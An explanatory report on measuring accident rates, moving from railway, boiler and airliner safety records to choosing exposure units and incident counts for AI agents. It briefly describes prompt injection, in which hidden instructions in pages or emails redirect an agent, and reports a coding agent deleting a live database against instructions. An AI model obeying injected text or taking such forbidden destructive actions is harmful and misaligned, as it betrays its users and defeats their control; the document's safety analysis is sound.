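Severity is heavy-tailed when very large accidents are rare but cause much of the harm, as with British train crashes. Evans lists 81 fatal crashes for 1967–2019. Two-thirds of them killed only one or two people, but the ten worst caused 175 of the 321 deaths. The table compares his list with a simple rule in which doubling the number of deaths halves the number of accidents at least that severe.

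| Deaths in the accident | Accidents in Evans's list | Accidents under the halving rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 81 | 81 |
| 2 or more | 44 | 41 |
| 5 or more | 18 | 16 |
| 10 or more | 5 | 8 |
| 30 or more | 3 | 3 |

Under this rule, the average number of deaths per accident depends on the maximum number an accident can cause. The average would be 4.5 if that maximum were 49, the highest in the list, and 6.8 if it were 500. The list can't show which maximum is right, because it contains no accident with hundreds of deaths.

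A short record is likely to miss the worst accidents. A random sample of ten of the 81 accidents has a two-in-three chance of missing all three of the worst, and without those three the average falls from 4.0 deaths per accident to 2.6. Records that include a disaster overstate the average, so the errors balance out across many records, but an analyst usually has only one.

British railways had a long period of this kind between the crashes at Hither Green in 1967 and Clapham Junction in 1988. In those 21 years, 56 fatal accidents killed 136 people, an average of 2.4 each, and the worst killed 13. The Clapham crash then killed 35, about a quarter as many as had died in the previous 21 years. Any period chosen because it falls between two disasters will look mild, but nobody before Clapham could have known that this one was about to end.

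Evans had finished a paper on the long decline in train accidents, using data up to 1997, but the journal had not yet published it when two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London on 5 October 1999. One train had passed a red signal and hit the other at a combined speed of 209 kilometres an hour, killing 31 people. Evans left his analysis unchanged to avoid "the temptation of being wise after the event". He added a postscript that included the crash and gave higher estimates of just over one fatal accident and just under four deaths a year.

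The disaster affected the two parts of the estimate differently. In Evans's later list, Ladbroke Grove raises the 1967–1999 accident count by 1 percent, from 77 to 78, but the death count by 11 percent.

The decline in accidents continued. In an update that ran to the end of 1999, Evans projected 26 fatal accidents for 2000–24, or about 14 if the railways installed the Train Protection and Warning System. They installed it, and only five happened, including those at Carmont and Talerddig. If the expected number had been 14, the chance of five or fewer would have been less than 1 percent. So a disaster can show that past averages understated severity even while accidents keep getting rarer.

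### New designs

The good record of early boilers was little use for judging the high-pressure boilers that Trevithick and others introduced. The stress in the wall of a cylindrical boiler equals the pressure times the radius, divided by the wall thickness. Raising the pressure from 10 to 30 pounds per square inch therefore triples the stress, unless the maker also narrows the boiler or thickens the plates. Recorded explosions in Britain rose steeply over the following decades, though more boilers and better records explain part of the increase.

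The *Sultana*'s boilers also had 24 narrow flues each, compared with two in a typical western boiler. River sediment clogged the hard-to-clean spaces between the flues.

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, entered service in 1976 and had no fatal crash until 25 July 2000, when one crashed just after leaving Paris and killed 113 people. Boeing's summary for that year gives Concorde a rate of 12.05 hull losses (planes damaged beyond economic repair) per million departures, about seven times the average of 1.75 for all jets since 1959. That single crash raised the rate so far because Concorde had flown so little. One loss at that rate implies about 83,000 flights.

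The record of other jets could not have revealed the danger from Concorde's tyres. Tyrepress' *Concorde "Had History Of Tyre Failures"* reports 57 tyre bursts on the runway since 1976, or about one for every 1,500 flights, and at least six cases of fuel tank damage before the Paris crash. In a text republished by the American aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), the French investigators wrote that tyre destruction was "not an improbable event on Concorde". But tyre destruction had never caused a fuel fire before that crash.

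The Boeing 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of the 737, which regulators first certified in 1967. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the MAX's two crashes partly to software called MCAS. The MAX's larger engines made it unstable in some situations, so Boeing added MCAS to push the nose down when it seemed too high. One faulty sensor could trigger MCAS repeatedly, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual.

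The first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018, killed 189 people, and the second, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157. KING 5, a Seattle television station, put the number of MAX flights by then at 650,000, which gives 3.1 fatal crashes per million flights. The flight count is unofficial but plausible. According to the committee, Boeing delivered nearly 150 planes between the crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. If earlier deliveries were steady, 650,000 flights means about six a day for each plane. That is rather high, so there may have been fewer flights, which would make the true crash rate higher.

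According to Boeing, the MAX had 0.27 fatal hull losses per million departures by the end of 2025, compared with 0.08 for the previous generation of 737s. The MAX's rate had fallen more than tenfold since the grounding because the plane had made about 7 million more flights without a fatal hull loss. But 0.27 is an average over flights before and after Boeing redesigned the software, so it isn't the rate for either version of the plane.

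In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts predicted that a fleet of 4,800 planes would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its 30-year life unless Boeing fixed the software. They assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If each plane made five flights a day, their forecast amounts to about 0.06 crashes per million flights, roughly a fiftieth of the rate implied by KING 5's figure. They also put the chance of another crash by March 2019 at only about 1 percent. The FAA let the planes keep flying, and in February 2019 its officials told members of Congress that the first crash was a "one-off".

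### How much a clean record proves

Even a perfect record leaves room for a substantial accident rate. Suppose every flight has the same chance p of a fatal accident, independently of the others. The chance of no accidents in n flights is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np). Taking logarithms gives np = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so:

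p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the accident rate after n flights without an accident. The limit is 3/n, because if the true rate were higher, a clean record of n flights would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The true rate may be far below the limit.

Before July 2000, Concorde had made about 83,000 flights without a fatal crash. From that record, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 36 crashes per million flights, about 20 times the average hull-loss rate for all jets. After the crash that month, the 95 percent range for Concorde's rate was 0.3 to 67 per million. A plane with the average hull-loss rate would have had about a 14 percent chance of at least one loss in that many flights, so the crash alone is weak evidence that Concorde was unusually dangerous, and its history of burst tyres is better evidence.

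The 737 MAX crashes are much harder to attribute to chance. At the previous generation's rate of 0.08 fatal crashes per million flights, the chance of two or more in 650,000 flights would have been less than one in 700.

The rule also applies to Britain's twelve years without a fatal train crash, from 2008 to 2019. Trains ran about 6.9 billion kilometres in that time, so the upper limit is 0.44 fatal crashes per billion kilometres. At 2019 traffic, that rate would mean a fatal crash about every four years. Evans's estimate of 0.289 was well below the limit.

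An airliner would need 30 million flights without a fatal accident to support a claim of no more than one in ten million flights. If any fatal accidents happen, it would need more flights.

| Fatal accidents so far | Upper limit on the rate | Flights needed to support one in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78 million |

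The commercial jets in Boeing's 2025 figures made 33.1 million departures that year, so 30 million flights is about eleven months of world traffic. The MAX fleet of March 2019 would have needed 42 years to make that many, at five flights a day for each plane. Since the grounding, the MAX has made about 6.7 million flights without a fatal hull loss, which puts the upper limit on its rate of such losses at 0.45 per million flights. It would take about 37 million such flights to show from the record alone that the MAX is at least as safe as the previous generation. Until then, the case for the redesigned plane rests mostly on engineering and tests.

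These calculations assume that flights are independent, and a shared cause of failure breaks that assumption. In the extreme case, flights come in groups of 1,000 that either all fail or all succeed. Thirty million flights then amount to only 30,000 separate trials, and the upper limit rises from one in ten million to one in 10,000.

Partial dependence matters too. For groups of m flights whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, a rough guide to the equivalent number of independent flights is:

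effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If flights come in groups of 1,000 with a correlation of only 0.01 within each group, 30 million flights provide as much information as about 2.7 million independent ones. The upper limit on the accident rate then rises to about 1.1 per million flights, eleven times as high as originally claimed.

Flights can also be poor evidence of safety if the dangerous condition never arises on them. Every 737 MAX had the same flawed software, but the flaw had no effect on most flights because the sensor worked. Hundreds of thousands of these flights provided no evidence about what would happen when the sensor failed. Engineers would have learned more from a thousand simulator sessions with a failed sensor than from another million ordinary flights.

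### Small accidents and large ones

Investigators can study small accidents and near misses without waiting for millions of flights or several disasters, and remove causes that might lead to a large accident.

The British railway record supports this approach. In the ten years before Ladbroke Grove, four fatal collisions happened after trains passed red signals that protected the paths of other trains. Each killed between one and seven people, for a total of 17. Ladbroke Grove had the same basic cause, so the danger was visible long before that accident killed 31 people. Evans estimated that such collisions made up about half of expected fatal accidents in 1999. His list has none from 2000 to 2019, after the railways fitted equipment to stop trains at red signals. But this equipment would not have prevented the two worst accidents in the list, Hither Green and Clapham.

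Concorde's investigators had more mixed results. BEA's *Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d'Oie in Gonesse* (2022), the FAA's copy of the French investigation report, describes the changes required after a burst tyre punctured a Concorde's fuel tanks at Washington in 1979. Airlines had to fit stronger wheels, tyres that could bear twice the normal load, and detectors for underinflated tyres. They also had to inspect the wheels and tyres before every take-off. After these changes, tyre bursts damaged the tanks only indirectly, mostly by breaking off nearby parts such as a water deflector.

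But engineers also concluded from the Washington leak that the risk of fire was limited, since the holes were small and the fuel was unlikely to ignite. After tests in 1980, they decided that the underside of the wings needed no extra protection. In 2000 a tyre ran over a metal strip that had fallen from another airliner. This time pressure inside the tank broke out a piece about 32 centimetres square, and the leaking fuel caught fire. Engineers had learned from the earlier accidents that burst tyres were dangerous, but not how a burst could destroy the plane.

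Boeing had a warning about MCAS before the MAX carried passengers. The House committee describes a simulator test in which a company test pilot took about ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told its customers or the FAA about the result.

The idea that small accidents predict large ones is often associated with Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer. In 1931 he proposed that for every accident causing a major injury there are 29 that cause minor injuries and 300 that cause none. People usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. If the ratio were fixed, halving minor accidents would also halve major ones, and safety managers could measure progress by counting minor accidents instead of waiting for major ones.

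Later data support the general shape. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, analysed about 1.75 million accidents reported by 297 companies. For each serious injury, he found about 10 minor injuries and 30 cases of property damage, and interviews suggested 600 near misses. Concorde's record has a similar shape on a smaller scale, with 57 tyre bursts, at least six damaged tanks and one disaster.

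The ratio of nonfatal to fatal accidents varies too much to be a law. Boeing's totals give 2.1 nonfatal accidents for each fatal one from 1959 to 2015, but 8.9 from 2016 to 2025. At the older ratio, the 275 nonfatal accidents of the last decade would have come with about 130 fatal ones, but there were 31. Better reporting of minor damage may explain some of the change over so long a period. But even between the last two decades, the rate of all accidents fell by 35 percent while the rate of fatal ones fell by 60 percent.

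The ratio of minor injuries to deaths also depends on who is in the accident. In British train accidents from 1978 to early 1996, Evans counted 36 minor injuries for each death among passengers and staff. Among other people, mostly in road vehicles that trains had hit, there were three for each death.

Many minor accidents have little to do with the ones that kill. Of the 36 jet accidents that Boeing lists for 2025, ten were tail strikes, in which the rear of the plane scraped the runway on landing. None injured anyone. In the three fatal accidents, a jet collided with an army helicopter, a cargo plane left the runway and hit a vehicle, and another cargo plane lost an engine at take-off. Preventing every tail strike would have reduced the accident count by more than a quarter without saving a life that year. Tail strikes still deserve investigation, because a faulty repair after one in 1978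 caused a Japan Airlines 747 to crash seven years later, killing 520 people.

RSSB's model of British railway risk, built on smaller failures, needs no fixed ratio and can include disasters that have not happened yet. But its results depend heavily on the modellers' assumptions. Its estimate of expected deaths in train crashes fell from 11.3 a year in 2001 to 6.7 in 2002, though neither figure included the new signal protection. Evans's estimate from past accidents was 4.3 in both years. Such a large real improvement in one year is unlikely, so most of the drop probably came from changes to the model and its data.

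## What to count as exposure for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that completes a task by taking a series of actions through software tools, such as searching a company's files, correcting a program or sending an email. Engineers and regulators have not agreed on a unit of exposure for agents, and few of the figures needed to calculate exposure are public.

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that researchers count the harms AI causes but not the opportunities for harm. Reported harms could double in a year because AI systems fail more often, because people notice or report more of the failures, or because people use AI twice as much.

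*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) quotes figures from Stanford University's AI Index of 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It interprets the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than they can make sure it is safe. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns against reading counts this way. The count can mislead because use may have grown by more than the 2.4-fold rise in incidents, in which case incidents per use fell.

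*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". For most kinds of AI, nobody outside the companies knows how much exposure there is, so researchers have had to improvise estimates. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) starts its estimate of deepfake software use from the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, that the main programs have received on the code-sharing site GitHub.

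Even with perfect records, someone would have to choose what to count. Miles work well for self-driving cars. Santoro's hardest case is medicine, where a hospital could count every AI output, every decision in which a clinician responds to one, or every patient visit that involves AI. Suppose a typical visit involves 300 outputs and 5 decisions, and one visit in 1,000 ends in harm. The accident rate is then one in 1,000 visits, one in 5,000 decisions or one in 300,000 outputs.

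### Seven possible units

A useful unit of exposure must be observable, and danger should grow roughly in proportion to it, as it does with miles on a railway. The unit should keep its meaning when a new generation of models arrives. It should also be hard for a developer to inflate, because a higher count lowers the accident rate even if nothing has become safer.

| Unit | Observable? | Does danger grow with it? | Comparable between model generations? | Hard to inflate? |
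|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Yes | Weakly | No | No |
| Tokens processed | By developers | Hardly | No | No |
| Hours of operation | In developers' own products | Weakly | No | No |
| Runs | In developers' own products | Partly | No, because runs are getting longer | Partly |
| Actions through tools | By developers | Partly | Partly | No |
| Hours of skilled human work | Only by estimate | Probably | Yes, mostly | Partly |
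| Actions weighted by permission | Partly | Yes, if the weights are right | Mostly | Partly |

Developers often publish their number of accounts, but use can vary widely between accounts. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, also sells an agent called Codex, which writes software and does other office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that fewer than 1 percent of active users on personal plans had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but that Codex produced 16.5 percent of the whole group's output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes. A developer can also gain accounts by merging two products or opening one to free users, and OpenAI has done both with Codex.

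Tokens are easy to count because developers charge for them, but token counts are a poor measure of risk. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can use orders of magnitude more tokens for a marginal improvement, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents. Token counts also differ between providers. The median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. If accidents in that group had risen tenfold, the accident rate per token would still have fallen by at least 80 percent.

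An agent's hours of operation depend on how fast its model works. Anthropic sells a fast mode of one Claude model that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If generating output took up all of an agent's time, the same work in fast mode would take 40 percent of the hours, so the same number of accidents would produce an hourly rate 2.5 times as high. Time spent waiting for a reply would add hours and lower the rate. Agent-hours also don't correspond to a person's working day. OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile of use had several agents working at once, for a total of about 71 hours a day.

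A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, which makes it the closest equivalent of a journey. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains why runs are hard to count. The company can follow a whole session in Claude Code, but many customers build their own agents and connect them to Claude through its API. Anthropic cannot reliably tell which of these agents' requests belong to the same session. Agents can also start other agents, so one request from a user could count as one run or as fifty. Some agents automatically check at intervals that a computer system is working. Almost nothing can go wrong in such a check, so a developer that counted each one as a run would greatly lower its accident rate.

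Actions are easier to count. Each time an agent runs a command, opens a file or sends a message, it makes a "tool call", which Anthropic can record even when it can't reconstruct the run. But most calls are harmless. In a sample of 998,481 calls through the API, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The number of calls also depends on how the agent works. By this measure, an agent that reads a file in ten pieces has ten times the exposure of one that reads it whole.

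Hours of skilled human work are the most comparable unit across model generations, because the time a person would need for a task does not depend on which model does it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, use this unit to measure task length in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. For real work, the hours must be estimated. Johnston and colleagues used an AI classifier to estimate them for a 0.1 percent sample of personal accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data.

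Estimates of this kind show trends better than levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift METR's task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time of those lengths by less than 10 percent. If the error is the same factor every year, it cancels out when one year's accident rate is divided by another's.

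Equal amounts of human work may carry different risks, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks were about equally hard for AI whether they took a person 2 minutes or 30. If each task is equally likely to fail, an hour of human work made up of twenty 3-minute tasks would produce ten times as many failures as an hour made up of two 30-minute tasks. The unit should also cover work that agents attempted but failed to complete, because a failed run can do damage, such as deleting a database, without replacing any human work.

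The remaining option is to weight each action by what the agent is permitted to change. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for heads of security, recommends asking what actions an agent can take and on whose behalf, and treats permission to read as a different concern from permission to write. Suppose reading a file counts as 1, a reversible change as 10 and an irreversible one as 1,000. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 800 are reads, 192 are reversible changes and 8 are irreversible, its exposure is:

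800 × 1 + 192 × 10 + 8 × 1,000 = 10,720

The eight irreversible actions make up three-quarters of the total. These weights are invented, and real ones would have to come from accident records that show how often each kind of action leads to harm.

Weighting exposure by an agent's permissions also creates a perverse incentive, because a company can raise its exposure, and so lower its accident rate, by giving agents more access than they need. Basing the weight on what each action changed would be safer, but those changes are hard for the model's developer to see. Anthropic, for example, could not tell whether the financial trades in its sample were real or simulated, and it believes that many apparent thefts of data were security tests.

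### Ten accidents and three trends

Suppose an agent has ten accidents in each of two years. In the first year, users give it a million short tasks, each a run of 10 actions. In the second year, they combine small tasks into larger ones, so there are half a million runs of 80 actions each. The extra actions only read files, so the number of irreversible actions is 80,000 in both years.

| Unit | Exposure, first year | Exposure, second year | Accidents per million, first year | Accidents per million, second year |
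|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 10 million | 40 million | 1 | 0.25 |
| Runs | 1 million | 0.5 million | 10 | 20 |
| Irreversible actions | 80,000 | 80,000 | 125 | 125 |

The developer could correctly report that accidents per action had fallen by three-quarters, and a critic could correctly reply that accidents per run had doubled, even though the agent was no better or worse at the actions that can't be undone.

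Agents are becoming capable of much longer runs. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months, or growing about eightfold a year. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

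Typical use has changed less than these tests suggest. In Claude Code, the median turn, meaning the time Claude works before it stops or the user interrupts, stayed at around 45 seconds in the months before February 2026. Only the longest turns grew much, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR's horizon is therefore a poor substitute for the average length of a run.

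In December 2025, 2.1 percent of personal Codex users gave it at least one task that a classifier estimated would take an experienced person more than eight hours. By May 2026, the share was 25.6 percent. An accident rate per run that covers both months therefore combines different kinds of work.

Airlines have a similar problem with passenger-miles, so departures are a better measure for them. Reading another hundred files before changing anything probably adds little risk, much like another hour of cruising. Irreversible actions may be like landings, which are a small part of flying but account for a large share of accidents. They make up 0.8 percent of tool calls, but nobody has measured what share of agent accidents they cause.

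If danger were instead spread evenly over a run, actions would be the right unit, as miles are for railways. An agent that reads web pages, for example, may meet hostile instructions on any of them, so each extra page adds risk. Until someone has measured where in a run accidents happen, it is most informative to publish accident rates both per run and per irreversible action. If the two rates move in opposite directions, the nature of the runs has probably changed.

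### Growth in agent use

No public series counts the runs or actions of all AI agents, so estimates of growth rely on users, spending and a few companies' reports. Trout and colleagues made the broadest estimate by combining user numbers, messages, tokens and business spending into an index for the most advanced general-purpose AI. The index rose 19-fold between 2023 and 2025. With any one component left out, the increase is between 15-fold and 34-fold. But the index includes ordinary chatbot use, which probably accounts for much of the total.

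Figures for particular agents are more relevant but cover shorter periods. Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Johnston and colleagues report that weekly Codex users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put the number at more than 5 million on 2 June. By late August it had reached 20 million, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), a Chinese news report.

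Huxiu also cites estimates from TickerTrends, an outside tracking company, that Codex grew by 20.8 percent and Claude Code by 5.2 percent in the four weeks to 10 August.

| Measure of use | Period | Growth | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of advanced AI use | 2023 to 2025 | 19-fold | 5.6 |
| Business spending on AI models, part of the index | 2023 to 2025 | 25-fold | 5.2 |
| Claude Code users | January to mid-February 2026 | 2-fold | 1–1.5 |
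| Weekly Codex users | January to June 2026 | Over 5-fold | Under 2.2 |
| Weekly Codex users | June to late August 2026 | About 4-fold | 1.3 |
| Codex, outside tracker | Four weeks to 10 August 2026 | 1.21-fold | 3.4 |
| Claude Code, outside tracker | Four weeks to 10 August 2026 | 1.05-fold | 13 |

The outside estimate for Codex is much lower than OpenAI's figures for the summer imply. One likely reason is that OpenAI changed what it counted. Its July milestones, from 6 million to 10 million users, combined Codex with a second product, ChatGPT Work. Some of the growth from 5 million to 20 million may therefore have come from people who were already using another OpenAI product.

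Agent use is growing fastest inside the AI companies. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, a data analysis by the research group Epoch AI, Emberson values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices customers pay. Those researchers have unusually free access to agents, so their use is not yet a good guide to use elsewhere.

User numbers can't keep growing at these rates. If 20 million users doubled every month, they would outnumber the world's population within nine months. Claude Code's growth had already slowed by August, when, according to Huxiu, most of the developers who were easy to win over had started using it. But work per user can keep growing after the number of users levels off. More than 10 percent of Codex users already run three or more agents at once at some point each week.

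### How fast the accident rate would have to fall

To keep the number of accidents constant, the accident rate has to halve in the time exposure takes to double. If exposure grows by a factor of g each year, the required halving time in months is:

12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

If use triples each year, g is 3 and the answer is 7.6 months. Tripling is a cautious assumption for 2026 because it is slower than the growth of the index or of Codex, though it is faster than the outside estimate for Claude Code in August.

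| Growth in use per year | Required halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 |
| 3-fold | 7.6 |
| 4.4-fold, as in the index | 5.6 |
| 10-fold | 3.6 |

Airlines' deaths per boarding halved about every nine years. If the use of agents triples every year, their accident rate would have to fall about 14 times as fast to keep the number of accidents constant. Airlines took almost half a century to reduce the risk 39-fold, and agents would have to do it in three years and four months. A much slower decline was enough for airlines because air traffic grew far more slowly than the use of agents.

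The accident rate for agents could fall faster than it did for older machines, for two reasons. A developer can correct a fault in every copy of a model at once, whereas owners replaced boilers and railway carriages over decades. And if safety depends more on experience than on the passage of time, rapid growth in use would also speed up learning. Neither argument shows that the rate can halve every 7.6 months, and no rate in the historical comparison fell nearly that fast.

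The target also depends on the unit. Suppose the number of runs triples each year and the average run triples in length, so the number of actions grows ninefold. To keep the total number of accidents constant, accidents per action must halve every 3.8 months or, equivalently, accidents per run must halve every 7.6 months. If a developer met the 7.6-month target for accidents per action instead, its accidents would triple each year.

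### Models that last only months

An airliner may fly for decades and keep adding to its record, but developers replace AI models far more quickly. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR's estimated time horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for the newer model. The new model could take on longer tasks that its predecessor usually failed at, and a record of shorter tasks is weak evidence about longer ones.

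The problem is worst for small users. Suppose a hospital runs a model 100 times a day and has no accidents in the 75 days before a new model arrives. By the rule of three, it can claim a rate of no more than one accident in 2,500 runs after those 7,500 runs. A developer whose customers make a million runs a day would have 75 million runs in the same period and, if none had an accident, could claim no more than one in 25 million. But most of those runs would be for other kinds of work, such as programming, which accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample.

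Ignoring the older model's record altogether would waste evidence, because the hospital's tools, permissions and staff may not have changed. One compromise is to count old runs at a discount:

effective exposure = new runs + w × old runs

Here w ranges from 0, if the old record is irrelevant, to 1, if the models are equally safe. After 1,000 runs with the new model, still without an accident, the hospital could claim an accident rate of at most one in 333 runs if w is 0, one in 833 if w is 0.2, or one in 2,833 if w is 1. Analysts could estimate w by checking how well the accident rates of earlier models predicted those of their successors, but they would need separate exposure figures for each model. Boeing's figures allow such comparisons for airliners because they list the 737 MAX separately from older 737s.

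Insurers face the same difficulty when they set prices. Trout and colleagues expect past loss records to go out of date too quickly for the usual pricing methods, and recommend realistic test results as a partial substitute. These tests, like simulator sessions for pilots, still need a measure of exposure, because someone has to estimate how often the dangerous situations happen in real work.

### Runs that fail together

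The rule of three requires runs to be independent, which is a poor assumption when millions of them use the same model. Trout and colleagues report that over 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers, so a fault in one model can affect thousands of companies on the same day.

In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads the text may follow them instead of its user's request. If a model is vulnerable to a certain wording, every agent built on it may be vulnerable too. Data from a hundred million runs before anyone discovered the wording would be almost useless for predicting what would happen afterwards.

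Even a weak connection between runs greatly reduces the evidence they provide. Suppose runs come in groups of a million, such as all the runs of one model in a day, and the correlation within each group is 0.0001. Using the approximation given earlier for airline flights:

effective n = 30,000,000 ÷ (1 + 999,999 × 0.0001) ≈ 297,000

If runs were independent, thirty million without an accident would support a claim that the accident rate is at most one in ten million. With this correlation, they support a limit of only about one in 100,000. The correlation is far too small to notice when comparing a few runs, and it matters only because so many runs share a cause.

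Exposure figures should be broken down by model version, and preferably by product and tools, because a million runs divided among ten unrelated models are better evidence about agents in general than a million runs of one model. This grouping affects how uncertain the accident rate is but not how to calculate it, so it matters less to someone who wants only the past rate.

### Data that only developers hold

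The companies that sell agents have the most useful exposure figures. Only they can count tool calls and tokens across all their customers, or break those totals down by model version. For products such as Codex and Claude Code, they also know the number of runs, how long each takes and how often a user steps in. Outsiders can estimate spending and user numbers, which are among the weakest measures of exposure.

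The reports that developers publish contain mostly shares and growth rates. Johnston and colleagues, for example, give Codex's share of output tokens and the growth in users relative to August 2025. A share can't serve as the denominator of an accident rate. Anthropic's finding that 0.8 percent of actions were irreversible would be far more useful with the total number of tool calls, because readers could then calculate how many irreversible actions there were.

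Outsiders also can't easily check these figures. The Next Web pointed out that every number in the Codex study comes from the company that sells Codex. To protect privacy, both companies used AI to classify conversations that their researchers did not read, which makes checking harder. Such classifications can be wrong. In Anthropic's own checks, Claude sometimes reported that a person was involved in an action when nobody was.

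A company may give an outside organisation access to its data but still limit what that organisation publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used confidential data to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Totals of runs and actions might be less sensitive than research data, but competitors would learn from them how quickly a company's business was growing.

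Even developers' records lack some of the necessary information. When a customer builds an agent through the API, the model's developer sees only the requests, while the customer knows what the agent may change, whether a person reviews its work, and whether a trade or an email went out. Counting irreversible actions across all agents would require both companies to keep records, use the same definition of a run, and have some way to link the requests in each run.

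## What to count as an AI agent accident, and the rates measured so far

An accident rate for AI agents also requires an accident count, but the organisations that record AI incidents disagree on what to include. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data, though nobody documented harm to a customer. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) includes both events among its 487 public records, but counts only the Replit case as actual harm.

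A usable count needs a definition of an accident, a severity scale and a rule for near misses. It also needs a way to tell whether the agent, its user or an attacker caused the harm, and an estimate of how many accidents go unreported.

### One accident or a thousand

Most official definitions of an AI incident are based on harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines one as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news reports, also includes events that nearly caused harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare these definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and find that none settles whether a fault that recurs, or harms many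 people, is one incident or many.

The choice of what to count can change the total by orders of magnitude. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which described between 10,014 and 110,025 instances because two entries summarised behaviour across whole platforms. A similar search of the OECD's news-based monitor produced 77 entries. After removing duplicates and summaries, they were left with three individual cases, which they counted as four instances of harm.

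Kumar and colleagues give an attack campaign one record, however many victims it has. That works for a catalogue of causes but would distort an accident rate. Suppose a faulty update makes agents delete files in 1,000 runs. Exposure would include all 1,000 runs, but the accident count would rise by only one. If runs are the unit of exposure, each run that causes harm should count as an accident. Labelling the shared cause would let statisticians see that the 1,000 accidents were not independent.

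Accident counts need a severity scale because a deleted spreadsheet matters less than a disabled hospital system. A simple scale could separate deaths, injuries, permanent losses above a fixed sum, and damage that the victim could undo. Public reports rarely contain enough detail to apply such a scale. Kumar and colleagues planned to sort events by financial loss but dropped those categories from their analysis because too few sources included the necessary information.

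### Near misses

Only 184 of the 487 records in the catalogue involve actual harm, and the share depends heavily on how each event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that someone reported responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

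Counting every record as an accident would mostly measure how hard researchers look for weaknesses. The largest source of records is one independent research site. A generative AI system itself acted in 336 records, and 24 percent of those involved harm. Excluding the ten most common sources raises that share to 40 percent.

Near misses are still worth collecting in a separate count. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine American industries and found that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold companies responsible, because people who fear a fine are less likely to report. American aviation separates the two. Its voluntary reporting system belongs to the regulator, the FAA, but is run by NASA, which cannot punish airlines and can promise anonymity. International aviation rules also require near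 misses to be investigated without assigning blame, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026).

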